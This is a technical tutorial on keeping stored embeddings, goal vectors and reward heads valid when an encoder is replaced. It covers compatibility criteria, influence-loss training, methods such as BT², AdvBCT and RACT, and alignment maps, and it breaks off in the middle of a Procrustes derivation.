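# Backward-Compatible Embeddings: Keeping Stored Vectors, Goals and Rewards Valid When the Encoder Changes

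## Why stored embeddings stop working when the encoder changes

An encoder is a trained neural network that turns an input, such as an image, a sentence or a robot's camera observation, into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Search engines, recommender systems and face recognition systems compute embeddings once and store them for later comparison, because comparing two embeddings takes far less computation than running a network on the original files again. But when engineers replace the encoder with a better one, the new embeddings usually can't be usefully compared with the stored ones. An encoder is backward compatible if a system can compare its new embeddings directly with the stored old ones at least as well as it could compare old embeddings with each other.

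### One image search

In a photo library with image search, the encoder turns each photo into an embedding once, and the system stores these embeddings as the gallery. When a user submits another photo, say of a dog, the encoder turns it into an embedding too, called the query. The system ranks the gallery by similarity to the query and returns the top photos.

The usual measure is cosine similarity:

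cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Many encoders scale every embedding to length 1, in which case ranking by cosine similarity gives the same order as ranking by ordinary distance.

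When the library's owner installs a better encoder, the straightforward remedy is backfilling, which means running the new encoder over every stored photo. Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, note that readers may have seen this when upgrading photo software, where search is unavailable until the program has re-indexed the whole collection. This is a nuisance for a personal library, but a much larger job for commercial galleries, which hold millions and sometimes billions of images. Bui, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Along the Arrow of Time*, add that reprocessing raises privacy concerns, especially with faces. Backfilling is sometimes impossible because the originals have been deleted under privacy or storage rules, as Biondi, Pernici and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Stationary (and Therefore Compatible) Representation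 is All You Need*.

If the owner skips the backfill and searches the old gallery with new queries, the search can return a meaningless ranking without raising an error. Google's *Embeddings*, the developer guide to its Gemini embedding models, warns that the spaces of gemini-embedding-001 and gemini-embedding-2 are incompatible and that anyone upgrading must re-embed all existing data. Both models output 3,072 numbers by default, and the cosine formula gives a value for any two nonzero vectors of equal length, so a program that mixes the models still runs and returns a ranking.

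Shen and colleagues measured how changing the encoder affects face search. They trained an old encoder on half the identities in a collection of about 1.7 million celebrity images, and independently trained a new encoder on all the identities. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the old encoder identified 59.34% of the people searched for when it embedded both the queries and the stored gallery, and the new encoder identified 76.88% when it embedded both. When the new encoder embedded the queries but the gallery still held the old encoder's embeddings, the search identified 0.0%.

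Current models behave the same way. *RELAY* (Wang, Qin and Zhang, 2026) tested searches for an image by its caption, using a new encoder for the captions and stored image embeddings from the old one. A new encoder from a different model family ranked the right image first for 0.06% of captions, compared with about 50% for the old system. A larger encoder from the same family as the old one did so for 0.03%, compared with about 61%. These scores are averages over two test galleries of 5,000 and 1,000 images, where picking images at random would also average 0.06%.

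### Why two good encoders disagree

Training moves the embeddings of similar inputs together and those of dissimilar inputs apart. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, usually depends only on distances or dot products between embeddings, as Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, explain. Suppose a training run has ended with a good set of embeddings. Rotate the whole set about the origin, or reflect it in a mirror through the origin. In matrix terms, multiply every embedding by an orthogonal matrix Q, one for which QᵀQ = I. Then for any two embeddings

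(Qa) · (Qb) = aᵀQᵀQb = aᵀb = a · b

Rotating or reflecting a whole set of embeddings leaves every dot product and distance unchanged. The training loss is therefore the same for the original set and all its rotated and reflected copies. The random starting weights, the order of the data and other chance factors determine which copy a training run produces. A rotation of a 3,072-dimensional space has about 4.7 million free parameters, so two runs will not produce the same copy by chance.

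In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained the same autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, several times from scratch on handwritten digits. They used only two numbers per embedding so that they could plot the results. The distances between digits were nearly the same each time, but the coordinates changed. They also compared two word-embedding models, FastText and Word2Vec, on about 20,000 words that both contain. The average cosine similarity between a word's two embeddings was 0.01. When they instead described each word by its similarities to 300 randomly chosen anchor words, computed within each model separately, the average similarity between the two descriptions rose to 0.86.

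Some independently trained encoders are approximately rotated copies of each other. In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) compared models that embed images and captions in one space (CLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA). Two models' embeddings of the same picture had a cosine similarity near zero. Centring the embeddings and applying a single orthogonal matrix raised it to roughly 0.8–0.9. This accounts for most of the disagreement, though exact copies would reach 1.

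Other work suggests that real encoder updates add some distortion to a pure rotation. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected the standard similarity measures for a bias that grows with network size. After the correction, networks for different kinds of data still agreed significantly on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also reports that the robust agreement is in relations between items rather than exact geometry.

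The argument applies to output embeddings that a system compares by distance or dot product, but it can fail for features in the middle of a network. Later layers usually apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate of those features separately, so the axes can matter. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports that randomly rotating the features of an image classifier with 92% accuracy lowered its accuracy significantly, and retraining could not undo the loss.

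How well a new encoder works with old vectors depends partly on the weights it started from. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning*, note that networks rarely produce compatible features even with the same data, method and architecture. But when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the new encoder from the same base model as the old one, with no compatibility constraint, it put the right image first for 67.45% of captions on the old gallery, against about 61% for the old system. Compatibility can also be partial. In a test on recognising pedestrians across cameras, Shen and colleagues got a mean average precision of 26.7% from a mixed pair of encoders trained without any compatibility term, where the old encoder alone reached 42.9%. Before discarding a gallery, it therefore makes sense to find out what the new encoder started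 from and to test its queries against the stored vectors.

### A cup, a shelf and a floor

A toy example shows the failure in isolation. A household robot has an encoder that outputs two numbers, and its world contains two situations.

| Observation | Old encoder | New encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cup on shelf | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Cup on floor | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The new encoder swaps the two coordinates. This is a reflection across the diagonal, so it is one of the orthogonal matrices above:

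Q = [[0, 1], [1, 0]], with QᵀQ = I

In each encoder, the two situations are √2 apart and have cosine similarity 0. Both encoders therefore get a perfect score on any test that uses one encoder at a time, such as whether it separates the shelf from the floor.

The robot's engineers used the old encoder to store the goal "the cup is on the shelf" as the vector (1, 0). The stored vector stays the same after the update, but the new encoder maps a cup on the shelf to (0, 1) and a cup on the floor to (1, 0). The similarity to the stored goal is now 0 for the shelf and 1 for the floor, so the cup on the floor now matches the goal. Because 1 is the highest possible similarity, a check for low similarity would not detect the error.

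Comparing the two sets of vectors would not reveal how the encoders differ either. Both encoders produce the set {(1, 0), (0, 1)}, with the same mean and the same spread. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a more general result for embeddings standardised to have equal variance in every direction and no correlation between directions. If two such spaces differ by a rotation, means and covariances from unpaired data cannot identify it. Paired samples, which are inputs that both encoders have processed, can. In a space of k dimensions, k pairs are enough if their embeddings span the space. The proof does not rule out using finer structure in the data, which sometimes reveals the rotation without any pairs. The cup example has no such structure, so someone has to run both encoders on the cup on the shelf and compare the results.

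### What counts as compatible

Shen and colleagues gave the field its formal definition. Each input x has a class y (the person in a face photo, or "shelf" and "floor" for the cup), and d is a distance between embeddings. In the strict sense, a new encoder is backward compatible with an old one if, for every pair of inputs,

d(new(xᵢ), old(xⱼ)) ≤ d(old(xᵢ), old(xⱼ)) when yᵢ = yⱼ

d(new(xᵢ), old(xⱼ)) ≥ d(old(xᵢ), old(xⱼ)) when yᵢ ≠ yⱼ

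When one of two old embeddings is replaced with its new version, a same-class pair must not end up farther apart than before, and a different-class pair must not end up closer. The swapped cup encoder violates both conditions. The distance between two "shelf" embeddings grows from 0 to √2, and the distance between a "floor" embedding and a "shelf" embedding shrinks from √2 to 0.

Nobody can check this criterion on a large system, because a gallery of a million images has about a trillion ordered pairs and new classes keep arriving after the test. A single bad pair is enough to break it. Biondi and colleagues proved that it can hold on average for encoders trained with fixed, evenly spaced class directions, assuming each class's cluster shrinks with every update. They also state that individual pairs can still violate the inequalities.

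Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval*, worked out which geometry makes the average come out right. Suppose all embeddings have length 1 and each class scatters evenly around a central direction. The average embedding of a class then points along that direction and has a length r between 0 and 1, which is nearer to 1 the tighter the cluster. If the classes are equally tight and their central directions stay where they were, the expected cosine similarity between a new embedding of one class and an old embedding of another is

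r_new × r_old × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two central directions. With old embeddings on both sides it is r_old × r_old × cos θ. Now let the new encoder have tighter clusters, so that r_new is larger than r_old. For two items of the same class, θ = 0 and cos θ = 1, and the expected similarity rises, as the first inequality requires. For different classes more than 90 degrees apart, cos θ is negative and the expected similarity falls, as the second requires. Below 90 degrees the tighter clusters would instead pull different classes closer together and break the second inequality. The condition that matters most here is the one about directions staying put. Independent training gives no reason to expect it, and the cup encoder violates it completely.

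For practical use Shen and colleagues proposed an empirical criterion:

M(new, old) > M(old, old)

M is an accuracy score on a fixed set of queries and a fixed gallery. Its first argument is the encoder used for the queries, and its second is the encoder used for the gallery. The left side is the cross-test, which compares queries embedded by the new encoder with stored embeddings from the old one. Its score must be higher than the score when the old encoder is used for both. Keeping the old encoder satisfies the strict criterion but fails this one because accuracy doesn't improve.

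The empirical criterion is easy to check but weak. It holds for the chosen test and may not hold for others, and because M is an average, an encoder can pass while getting some queries wrong that its predecessor got right. The criterion also doesn't cover a partly backfilled gallery. In one of the upgrades that Wang and colleagues ran, a method called BT² scored 61.27% on the untouched gallery, compared with roughly 50% for the old system, and 72.32% after backfilling was complete. With a tenth of the gallery re-encoded, it scored only 13.81%. The scores of old and new gallery items were on different scales, so one version crowded the other out of the top ranks. When the researchers recalibrated the scores on the same embeddings, accuracy at that point rose to 61.42%.

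If an encoder passes, the next thing to know is how much of the benefit it delivers. The update gain measures that:

G = [M(new, old) − M(old, old)] / [M(new\*, new\*) − M(old, old)]

The term new\* stands for the best available variant of the new encoder, usually one trained without regard for compatibility. The upper bound is M(new\*, new\*), its accuracy after a complete backfill, and the lower bound is M(old, old), the accuracy if the owner changes nothing. A gain of 0 means that new queries don't improve accuracy on the old gallery, and a gain of 1 means that they improve it as much as a complete backfill would.

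In the face search above, the lower and upper bounds are 59.34% and 76.88%, a difference of 17.54 points. An encoder that Shen and colleagues trained for compatibility scored 67.23% in the cross-test, 7.89 points above the lower bound, so its gain was 7.89 / 17.54, or about 45%. The same encoder's gain was only 26% on a second task, deciding whether two photos show the same person, so the gain depends on the test as well as the encoder. The encoder that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned from the shared base model has a gain of about 49%, even though it had no compatibility training.

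The gain is meaningful only if the encoder has first passed the cross-test. It also becomes erratic when the two bounds are close together, because a small denominator can make a trivial improvement look large. In the extreme case of the cup encoder, M(new, old) is 0 and M(old, old) and M(new, new) are both 1, so the formula divides by zero.

### Stored goals and rewards

Agents, like search galleries, can depend on one encoder's coordinates. An agent may carry a goal embedding, a stored vector that it earns reward for approaching, like the robot's (1, 0). Or it may carry a reward head, a small model trained to read a reward from the encoder's embeddings. If the robot's reward head returns the first coordinate, it gives a reward of 1 for a cup on the shelf before the update and 1 for a cup on the floor afterwards. The reward referent is the state of the world that the designers meant a goal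 or reward head to pick out, which for the robot is the cup on the shelf. The nearest evidence from deployed systems concerns recommenders, where Maystre and colleagues observe that downstream models trained on one version of the embeddings cannot work with the next. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) gives the underlying reason. When embeddings and a prediction layer are trained together, rotating the embeddings and changing the layer to match leaves every prediction the same, so the layer fits its own encoder and need not fit another. Retrieval engineers have developed training losses that tie a new encoder to the old space, maps that carry vectors from one space to the other, and ways to re-encode with less computation. They judge all of these by averages over many queries, and a search engine that finds the right image two times in three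 is still useful. A robot with one stored goal needs that particular goal to remain valid. Can the same methods keep a goal or reward head on its referent when the encoder changes?

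## Training the new encoder to match the old embeddings

Each training run produces a randomly rotated copy of a good set of embeddings. Engineers who control the training can add a term to the loss that favours the old encoder's copy. Shen and colleagues call this backward-compatible training. They build the extra term from the old system's classifier, which helped train the old encoder but isn't needed for search.

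### The influence loss

Engineers often train a face encoder as part of a classifier. The encoder turns a photo into an embedding z, and a small classifier on top turns z into a probability for each person in the training set. In its simplest form the classifier holds one weight vector w per person, scores each person by a dot product and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(y | z) = exp(w_y · z) / Σ_c exp(w_c · z)

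The sum runs over all the people c in the training set. The loss for a photo of person y is −log p(y | z), which is small when the classifier gives the right person a high probability. Training adjusts the encoder and the classifier together, but the search engine needs only the encoder afterward.

Shen and colleagues keep the old classifier and train the new encoder on

L(new classifier, new encoder; new data) + λ L(old classifier, new encoder; compatibility data)

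The term on the left is the ordinary loss. The one on the right is the influence loss, and the number λ sets its weight. A training step goes as follows:

1. The new encoder embeds a batch of photos.
2. The new classifier, which is still learning, classifies the embeddings. Its errors give the ordinary loss.
3. The old classifier, whose weights stay frozen, classifies the embeddings of those photos that belong to the compatibility data. Its errors give the influence loss.
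4. The training program adds the two losses and adjusts the new encoder and the new classifier to lower the total.

The cup example shows why this works. Suppose the old classifier's weight vectors are (1, 0) for "shelf" and (0, 1) for "floor". If a new encoder maps a cup on the shelf to (1, 0), the old classifier gives "shelf" a probability of 0.73, and the influence loss is 0.31. The swapped encoder maps the same cup to (0, 1), which lowers the probability to 0.27 and raises the influence loss to 1.31. The ordinary loss can be 0.31 for both encoders, because the new classifier's weight vectors can be swapped too, so only the influence loss is lower for the encoder that matches the stored goal.

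The compatibility data can be the old training set, for which the old classifier already has a weight vector per class. But a new encoder usually comes with new training data, and the old classifier has no weights for people who appear only in that data. Shen and colleagues offer two ways to include them. The first synthesizes each missing weight vector by averaging the old encoder's embeddings of that person's training photos. The second is distillation, in which the old encoder and classifier turn a photo of the new person into a probability distribution over the people in the old training set. Training then pushes the new encoder's embedding of the photo to produce the same distribution through the old classifier.

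The new embedding may also be longer than the old one. When Shen and colleagues went from 128 numbers to 256, they fed only the first 128 to the old classifier and compared only those with the old gallery, so the other 128 did not have to match the old embedding. They also tried a learned linear layer to convert between the two lengths, but it did not work.

### The face search experiment

In the face search described earlier, both encoders were 101-layer networks with 128-number embeddings. Shen and colleagues tested them on IJB-C, a benchmark with about 130,000 images of 3,531 people. The table shows the share of people identified by new encoders trained in different ways. The old encoder alone identified 59.34%.

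| Training of the new encoder | New queries, old gallery | New queries, new gallery |
|---|---|---|
| No tie to the old encoder | 0.0% | 76.88% |
| L2 penalty | 0.50% | – |
| Influence loss, old classes only | 67.23% | 73.86% |
| Influence loss with distillation | 69.02% | 73.56% |
| Influence loss with synthesized weights | 70.70% | 74.40% |

With synthesized weights the update gain is

G = (70.70 − 59.34) / (76.88 − 59.34) = 11.36 / 17.54 ≈ 0.65

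The owner gets about two thirds of the benefit of a full backfill without re-encoding any stored photos. The basic influence loss, which leaves out the new classes, gave 45%, so including them helps.

In the right-hand column, an encoder trained with the basic influence loss reaches 73.86% after a complete backfill, 3.02 points less than the unconstrained encoder. Synthesized weights narrow the gap to 2.48 points and also give the best cross-test result, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer the basic version.

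The obvious alternative, an L2 penalty, adds half the squared distance between an image's new and old embeddings to the loss. It failed almost completely, and Shen and colleagues suggest that matching point by point is too local and restrictive. I would not generalise from this result, given later work. In *Hot-Refresh Model Upgrades with Regression-Alleviating Compatible Training in Image Retrieval*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2022) achieved usable compatibility by training new encoders to place each image close to its own old embedding and away from the old embeddings of other classes. They also cite earlier work by Budnik and Avrithis in which simply maximising the cosine similarity between an image's two embeddings did best in cross-model tests.

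The benefit of the influence loss also depends on the old encoder. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with old encoders trained on 25% and 90% of the data. The 25% encoder scored 26.84% alone and 34.24% with queries from the new encoder, a gain of about 15%. Poor stored vectors limit what better queries can achieve. The 90% encoder scored 74.52% alone and 74.57% with new queries, a gain of 2%, and the new encoder was slightly worse than the old one at deciding whether two photos show the same person (86.27% against 86.58%). When the old encoder is already nearly as good as the new one, the accuracy lost by tying the new encoder to the old can cancel the improvement.

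### Two updates that failed

Shen and colleagues also changed the network's design. A deeper network passed the cross-test with 68.71%, and the same network with 256-dimensional embeddings passed with 69.45%. Two other changes broke compatibility.

In one case, the new encoder ended in a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the cross-test fell to 17.73%. The old embeddings had both positive and negative entries, so an encoder that can't output negative numbers can't produce vectors in most of the directions in which the old classes lie.

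In the other, the old encoder was trained with plain softmax, the formula above, and the new one with a cosine margin loss, which uses only angles and enforces a margin between classes. The cross-test gave 45.46%, against 54.16% for the old encoder alone. But when the old encoder was trained with a version of softmax that also uses only angles, switching to the cosine margin loss raised the score from 64.32% to 71.16%.

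The detailed results show that these failures differ in kind. With the ReLU, the share of searches that ranked the right person first fell from 87.25% to 52.58%, while with the changed loss it hardly moved, from 85.42% to 85.37%. Identification at a fixed false-positive rate also requires the similarity to exceed a threshold, so the changed loss apparently disturbed the scores but left the order of the results intact. An agent that counts its goal as reached when the similarity passes a stored threshold would be vulnerable to that failure, and a test that only measures rankings would miss it.

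### What the tie costs

The new encoder's 3-point loss in face search is an example of a general conflict between compatibility and performance. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *BT²* that the strict definition of compatibility can force a new embedding to be almost identical to the old one.

Suppose all embeddings have length 1, and two stored photos of the same dog, A and B, lie 60 degrees apart. The old encoder puts a query photo of this dog exactly midway between them, 30 degrees from each. Strict compatibility requires the new query embedding to be no farther from A or B than the old one was. Any move towards A increases the angle to B, and a sideways move increases both angles, so the new encoder has to put the query exactly where the old one did. Zhou and colleagues also proved the approximate version. If the old query lies about 6 degrees off the plane through A and B, their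 bound keeps the new one within about 10 degrees of it.

Strict compatibility can preserve an old error. If the database also contains a photo of a wolf 5 degrees from the query, the old search returns the wolf. The new search does too, because the query can't move, no matter how well the new network could have distinguished the two animals.

Practical training enforces compatibility only on average, which makes the conflict milder, but the new encoder can still inherit the old one's errors. Synthesized weights are averages of old embeddings, so if the old encoder could barely distinguish two new people, their weight vectors will nearly coincide, and the influence loss will push the new embeddings of both people in nearly the same direction. Distillation copies the old classifier's probabilities, including the wrong ones. The basic influence loss is safer because it uses the correct labels,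 but it still imposes the old arrangement of classes.

The weight λ controls the balance. Zhang and colleagues tested different values on landmark photo search, measuring mean average precision, which is higher when the right images rank nearer the top. The old encoder scored 9.91%. Raising λ from 0.1 to 5 increased the cross-test score from 10.66% to 11.24% but lowered the score after a full backfill from 15.64% to 14.32%.

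The effect of compatibility training on the new encoder's own accuracy varies a lot. When Zhou and colleagues moved from an encoder trained on 50 classes of small images to one trained on 100, the influence loss cut the new encoder's accuracy from 62.7% to 56.1%. The new encoder also failed the cross-test, finding a right image first for 23.5% of queries, against 33.6% for the old encoder. (It would have passed, by 60.4% to 55.4%, if the test had counted a right image anywhere in the top five.) In Shen and colleagues' test on recognising pedestrians, the compatible encoder scored 60.1% and the unconstrained one 60.3%. *Boundary-aware Backward-Compatible Representation via Adversarial Learning in Image Retrieval* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that some compatible encoders beat their unconstrained counterparts, for example by 82.78% to 81.15% in a search for Paris landmarks. A well-chosen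 compatibility constraint may act as useful extra training. The only sure way to measure the effect for a particular update is to train an unconstrained encoder as well and compare the two.

If the owner plans to backfill the gallery, compatibility helps only until the old vectors are replaced, but the loss of accuracy lasts until the next encoder arrives. An owner who can re-encode everything in a weekend should probably train without the compatibility constraint.

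### Giving the new encoder more room

Several later methods try to keep the old gallery usable while restricting the new encoder less. Pan and colleagues' method, AdvBCT, does this with a boundary around each class. It computes the centre of the class's old embeddings and the distance from the centre to the farthest one. The training loss penalises a new embedding only if it falls outside the boundary. A few outliers could make the farthest distance far too large, so AdvBCT learns the boundary's radius for each class, between that distance and a preset threshold.

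AdvBCT also uses adversarial training. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to classify whether an embedding came from the old or the new encoder, and trains the new encoder to produce embeddings that the discriminator can't distinguish from the old ones. If the new encoder succeeds, the two sets of embeddings have the same distribution.

The cup example suggests that the adversarial part alone can't work, because the swapped encoder produces exactly the same set of vectors as the old one, so no discriminator could tell them apart. Pan and colleagues' results support this. They trained an old encoder on 30% of a landmark collection and new ones on all of it, then searched for Paris landmarks, where the old encoder scored 75.45%. The cross-test score was 4.40% with the ordinary loss and the adversarial part, 77.18% with the ordinary loss and the boundary, and 78.55% with all three.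 The boundary accounts for nearly all the improvement, since it uses labels to specify which embeddings belong together.

Pan and colleagues also ran AdvBCT and four earlier methods under one protocol, which makes the comparison fairer than most in this field. On their combined score for compatibility and the new encoder's own accuracy, AdvBCT ranked first for two of the four kinds of update and close behind the leader for the other two. The differences were often small. In a search for Oxford landmarks after an update that added new classes, the old encoder scored 54.34%, the influence loss 53.43% and AdvBCT 54.82%. Of the two methods, only AdvBCT beat the old encoder, but its half-point lead is weak evidence because other researchers who use this test describe it as having just 70 queries.

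Zhou and colleagues make room by adding dimensions. The extreme version would run both encoders on every new image and concatenate the two embeddings. Each new query would then contain an exact old embedding for searching the old gallery, and the new part would be unconstrained. But this requires two encoder runs per image, and the vectors grow by a full embedding with each update.

Their method, BT², aims for the same effect with one network and only a few extra numbers. Take old and new embeddings of 128 numbers each, with 32 to be added:

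1. The network learns a block of 128 numbers that imitates an independently trained new encoder.
2. A learned orthogonal matrix re-expresses this block in new coordinates. As with the rotations described earlier, every dot product stays the same, so the block loses no information.
3. The method takes 96 of the resulting numbers and joins them to 32 extra ones that can hold whatever the old embedding contained and the new one lacks. Another orthogonal matrix mixes these 128, and training matches the result to the old embedding.
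4. The 32 numbers left over from the rotated block stay out of the match. They can hold what the new encoder has learned that conflicts with the old space.

The final embedding has 160 numbers, and the system uses only the 128 matched ones to search the old gallery. On the update from 50 to 100 classes, BT² scored 38.7%, compared with 23.5% for the influence loss and 33.6% for the old encoder. Its accuracy on a new gallery was 64.4%, slightly better than the unconstrained encoder's 62.7%. The change of basis matters, because when Zhou and colleagues added 32 numbers to an encoder trained with the influence loss without changing the basis, cross-test accuracy was 22.1%.

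BT² requires first training an unconstrained encoder for the network to imitate. Its embeddings also get longer with each update, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the owner will eventually have to backfill.

### Fixing the class directions in advance

The influence loss makes each new encoder follow the arrangement its predecessor happened to learn. The alternative is to choose the arrangement before training any encoder and never change it. Biondi and colleagues do this with a classifier whose weight vectors point to the corners of a regular simplex, which generalises the triangle and the tetrahedron. In d dimensions there are d + 1 such directions, and any two have a cosine similarity of −1/d, so they are slightly more than 90 degrees apart, as the geometry described earlier requires.

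Training adjusts the encoder but not the classifier. Each class has its own corner, and the unused corners are reserved for future classes. These unused corners still contribute to the denominator of the probability formula, so the loss pushes images from current classes away from them. When a new encoder is trained with the same classifier, its classes end up around the same corners. Embeddings that keep their place are called stationary.

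*Stationary Representations* (Biondi, Pernici and colleagues, 2024) modelled classes as balls and used ordinary distance, and could show only that the same-class inequality holds on average. The 2026 proof described earlier covers both inequalities because it models classes as caps on a sphere and uses cosine distance.

Keeping the class centres in place doesn't control how the images within a class are arranged, so Biondi and colleagues add a contrastive loss, which moves each image's new embedding towards its own previous embedding and away from the previous embeddings of other images. They tested the combination on a harder kind of update, in which engineers keep fine-tuning an encoder and twice replace it with a better one trained from scratch. Over seven versions, later encoders passed the cross-test on 95% of version pairs, while encoders trained with the influence loss, adapted to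 the same setting, passed on none.

The advantage is less clear for a single ordinary update. When Biondi and colleagues fine-tuned an encoder once on small everyday images, the fixed classifier scored 48.48% in the cross-test, the influence loss 41.14%, and plain fine-tuning with some old training images mixed in 39.25%. The order reversed on photos of birds, where plain fine-tuning scored 46.26%, the influence loss 43.71% and the fixed classifier 42.52%. All six results passed. Fine-tuning starts from the old encoder's weights, and that alone may keep the new embeddings close enough to the old ones after a single update.

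This approach has two practical obstacles. First, the number of dimensions has to grow with the number of classes, because each class needs its own corner and d dimensions allow only d + 1 corners. In their largest face experiment, Biondi and colleagues reserved 22,000 classes, so each embedding had 21,999 numbers, compared with 768 for the competing methods. At four bytes per number, embeddings for a million images would take about 88 gigabytes instead of 3. Second, the fixed classifier has to be used from the start. The replacement encoders in these experiments represent models downloaded from elsewhere, but Biondi and colleagues had trained them with the same classifier. An encoder that someone else trained in the usual way would need further training with it, and a gallery made by an ordinary old encoder would remain in the wrong arrangement.

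### Searches that were right and become wrong

The cross-test score is an average, so it doesn't show how many individual searches got worse. In the face search, the old encoder was right on about 593 searches in 1,000, and with new queries and the basic influence loss, about 672 were right. That gain could occur with no search getting worse, or with as many as 328 going from right to wrong while 407 go from wrong to right.

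A case that was right before the update and is wrong afterwards is called a negative flip. Zhang and colleagues measured these in image search while the owner re-encodes the gallery in the background. Their negative flip rate is

(searches right on the old gallery and wrong during the upgrade) / (searches right on the old gallery)

They traced many flips to the mixture of old and new vectors in the gallery. A compatible new query may be fairly similar to the old embedding of the right image. But once the owner re-encodes part of the gallery, the new embedding of a wrong image can be even more similar to the query, because the new encoder produced both. The influence loss doesn't prevent this because it never compares new embeddings with each other. The collapse of BT² on a partly re-encoded gallery, described earlier, was a severe case of the same problem.

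Their method, RACT, adds those comparisons to the loss. Write s for cosine similarity, x for a training image, k for images of other classes in the same batch and τ for a scaling constant. The added loss is

−log [ P / (P + Σ_k exp(s(new(x), old(k)) / τ) + Σ_k exp(s(new(x), new(k)) / τ)) ]

where P = exp(s(new(x), old(x)) / τ). To make it small, a new embedding must be more similar to its own old version than to any wrong image, whichever encoder embedded the wrong image. Without the last sum, this is an ordinary compatibility loss.

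RACT reduced flips during backfilling, though Zhang and colleagues say flips are still far from eliminated. Before any of the gallery was backfilled, the new encoder beat the old one in 15 of 18 combinations of network, training data and test set when trained with RACT, compared with 7 when trained with the ordinary compatibility loss. Many of the margins were small, and two of the three test sets had only 70 queries each. The experiments also do not cover flips that remain after the backfill is complete.

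If an agent has only one stored goal, a single negative flip can make the whole update a failure. None of the losses in this section guarantees that a particular vector will keep its meaning.

### Encoders trained on captions

The influence loss needs an old classifier, but many current encoders were trained without one. Models such as CLIP learn to give matching images and captions similar embeddings, so they have no class weights to freeze.

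Zhou and colleagues tested a related case, with CLIP's caption encoder as the old encoder and an image classifier as the new one. They searched with automatically generated captions and counted a search as correct if the top image came from the right class. Accuracy was 11.7% with CLIP's own two encoders, 11.4% with BT² and 9.1% with the influence loss. Zhou and colleagues describe the BT² result as backward compatible. It narrowly fails the rule that the new score must be higher than the old one, but it passes on mean average precision, with 13.6% against CLIP's 7.0%.

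*Towards Cross-Modal Backward-Compatible Representation Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Jang and Lim, 2025) addresses upgrades from one CLIP-type model to another. Jang and Lim train a small module to map the new model's embeddings into the old model's space, starting with text alone. Because such models put captions and images in one space, a module that learns to map captions should also be roughly right for images. It then needs far fewer image–caption pairs to complete its training, and this later stage no longer uses the old model. The new model's original weights stay unchanged, which preserves what it has learned. Jang and Lim report that the approach works on standard tests of searching for images by caption and captions by image. The method is close to fitting a map between two finished encoders, whereas earlier work retrained large models to match an old gallery.

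### When this route is open

Training for compatibility requires being able to train or fine-tune the new encoder. A company that builds its own face search can do this, but a customer who buys embeddings through a web service must rely on the provider to have done it. Users can fine-tune an encoder whose weights are public if they have suitable data.

The influence loss needs the old classifier's weights and labelled images of the classes it knows, which in practice means the old training set or something close to it. If the classifier is lost but the old encoder still runs, engineers can build a substitute by averaging the old embeddings for each class, as with the synthesized weights. They can also use a loss that compares embeddings directly, such as RACT's. Before a long training run, they should check that the new encoder can produce the same range of values as the old one and that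 the two encoders' training losses measure similarity in the same way, since Shen and colleagues' two failures came from such mismatches.

None of these methods requires the original items, so they are most useful when the originals are no longer available or the gallery is so large that backfilling would take months. Encoders can also stay compatible over a chain of updates this way, at least for the three versions that Shen and colleagues tried.

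The influence loss constrains only what the compatibility data covers, so if no training image shows a cup on a shelf, it does not directly constrain the embedding of the robot's stored goal. The robot's developers could add images of cups in both places, labelled "shelf" and "floor", and use the old encoder's average embedding for each label as the class weights. If they cannot retrain the new encoder, they have to fit a map between its embedding space and the old one instead.

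## Fitting a map between two finished encoders

An alignment map is a function that converts vectors from one encoder's space to another's. Engineers fit it after both encoders are finished, so they need no control over training and can use encoders available only through a web service. The new encoder doesn't change, so they can discard a bad map without losing anything. Recent experiments give conflicting results on whether searching through a map works better than keeping the old encoder.

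### The procedure

The usual arrangement is a backward map, from the new space to the old:

1. Take a sample of items and encode each one with both encoders. These are the paired samples.
2. Fit a function g that turns each item's new embedding into something close to its old embedding.
3. Encode every incoming query with the new encoder and apply g to the result.
4. Search the old gallery with the mapped query.

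The fit usually minimises the mean squared error. If item j has the new embedding b_j and the old embedding a_j, and there are N items, the quantity to minimise is

(1/N) Σ_j ‖g(b_j) − a_j‖²

Fitting the map takes little computation. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) used 20,000 pairs for a gallery of a million items, and fitting took about a minute at most. Applying the map added less than 10 microseconds to each search. If the sampled items come from the gallery, their old vectors are already stored, so the engineers need the items' source records but not a working copy of the old encoder.

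A map that reduced the error to zero on every input would turn each new query into exactly the vector the old encoder would have produced, so the search would return the old results. Any improvement on the old encoder therefore has to come from differences between the mapped query and the old one.

### Finding the best rotation

Independently trained encoders often produce approximately rotated copies of the same arrangement of vectors. An orthogonal matrix R can undo a rotation or reflection. Finding the best R is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which Peter Schönemann solved in 1966.

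Put the old embeddings of the paired samples in the columns of a matrix A and the new ones in the columns of B, in the same order. The task is to minimise ‖A − RB‖², the sum of the squares of all the entries, subject to RᵀR = I. Multiplying by R doesn't change the length of any column, so

‖A − RB‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(RBAᵀ)

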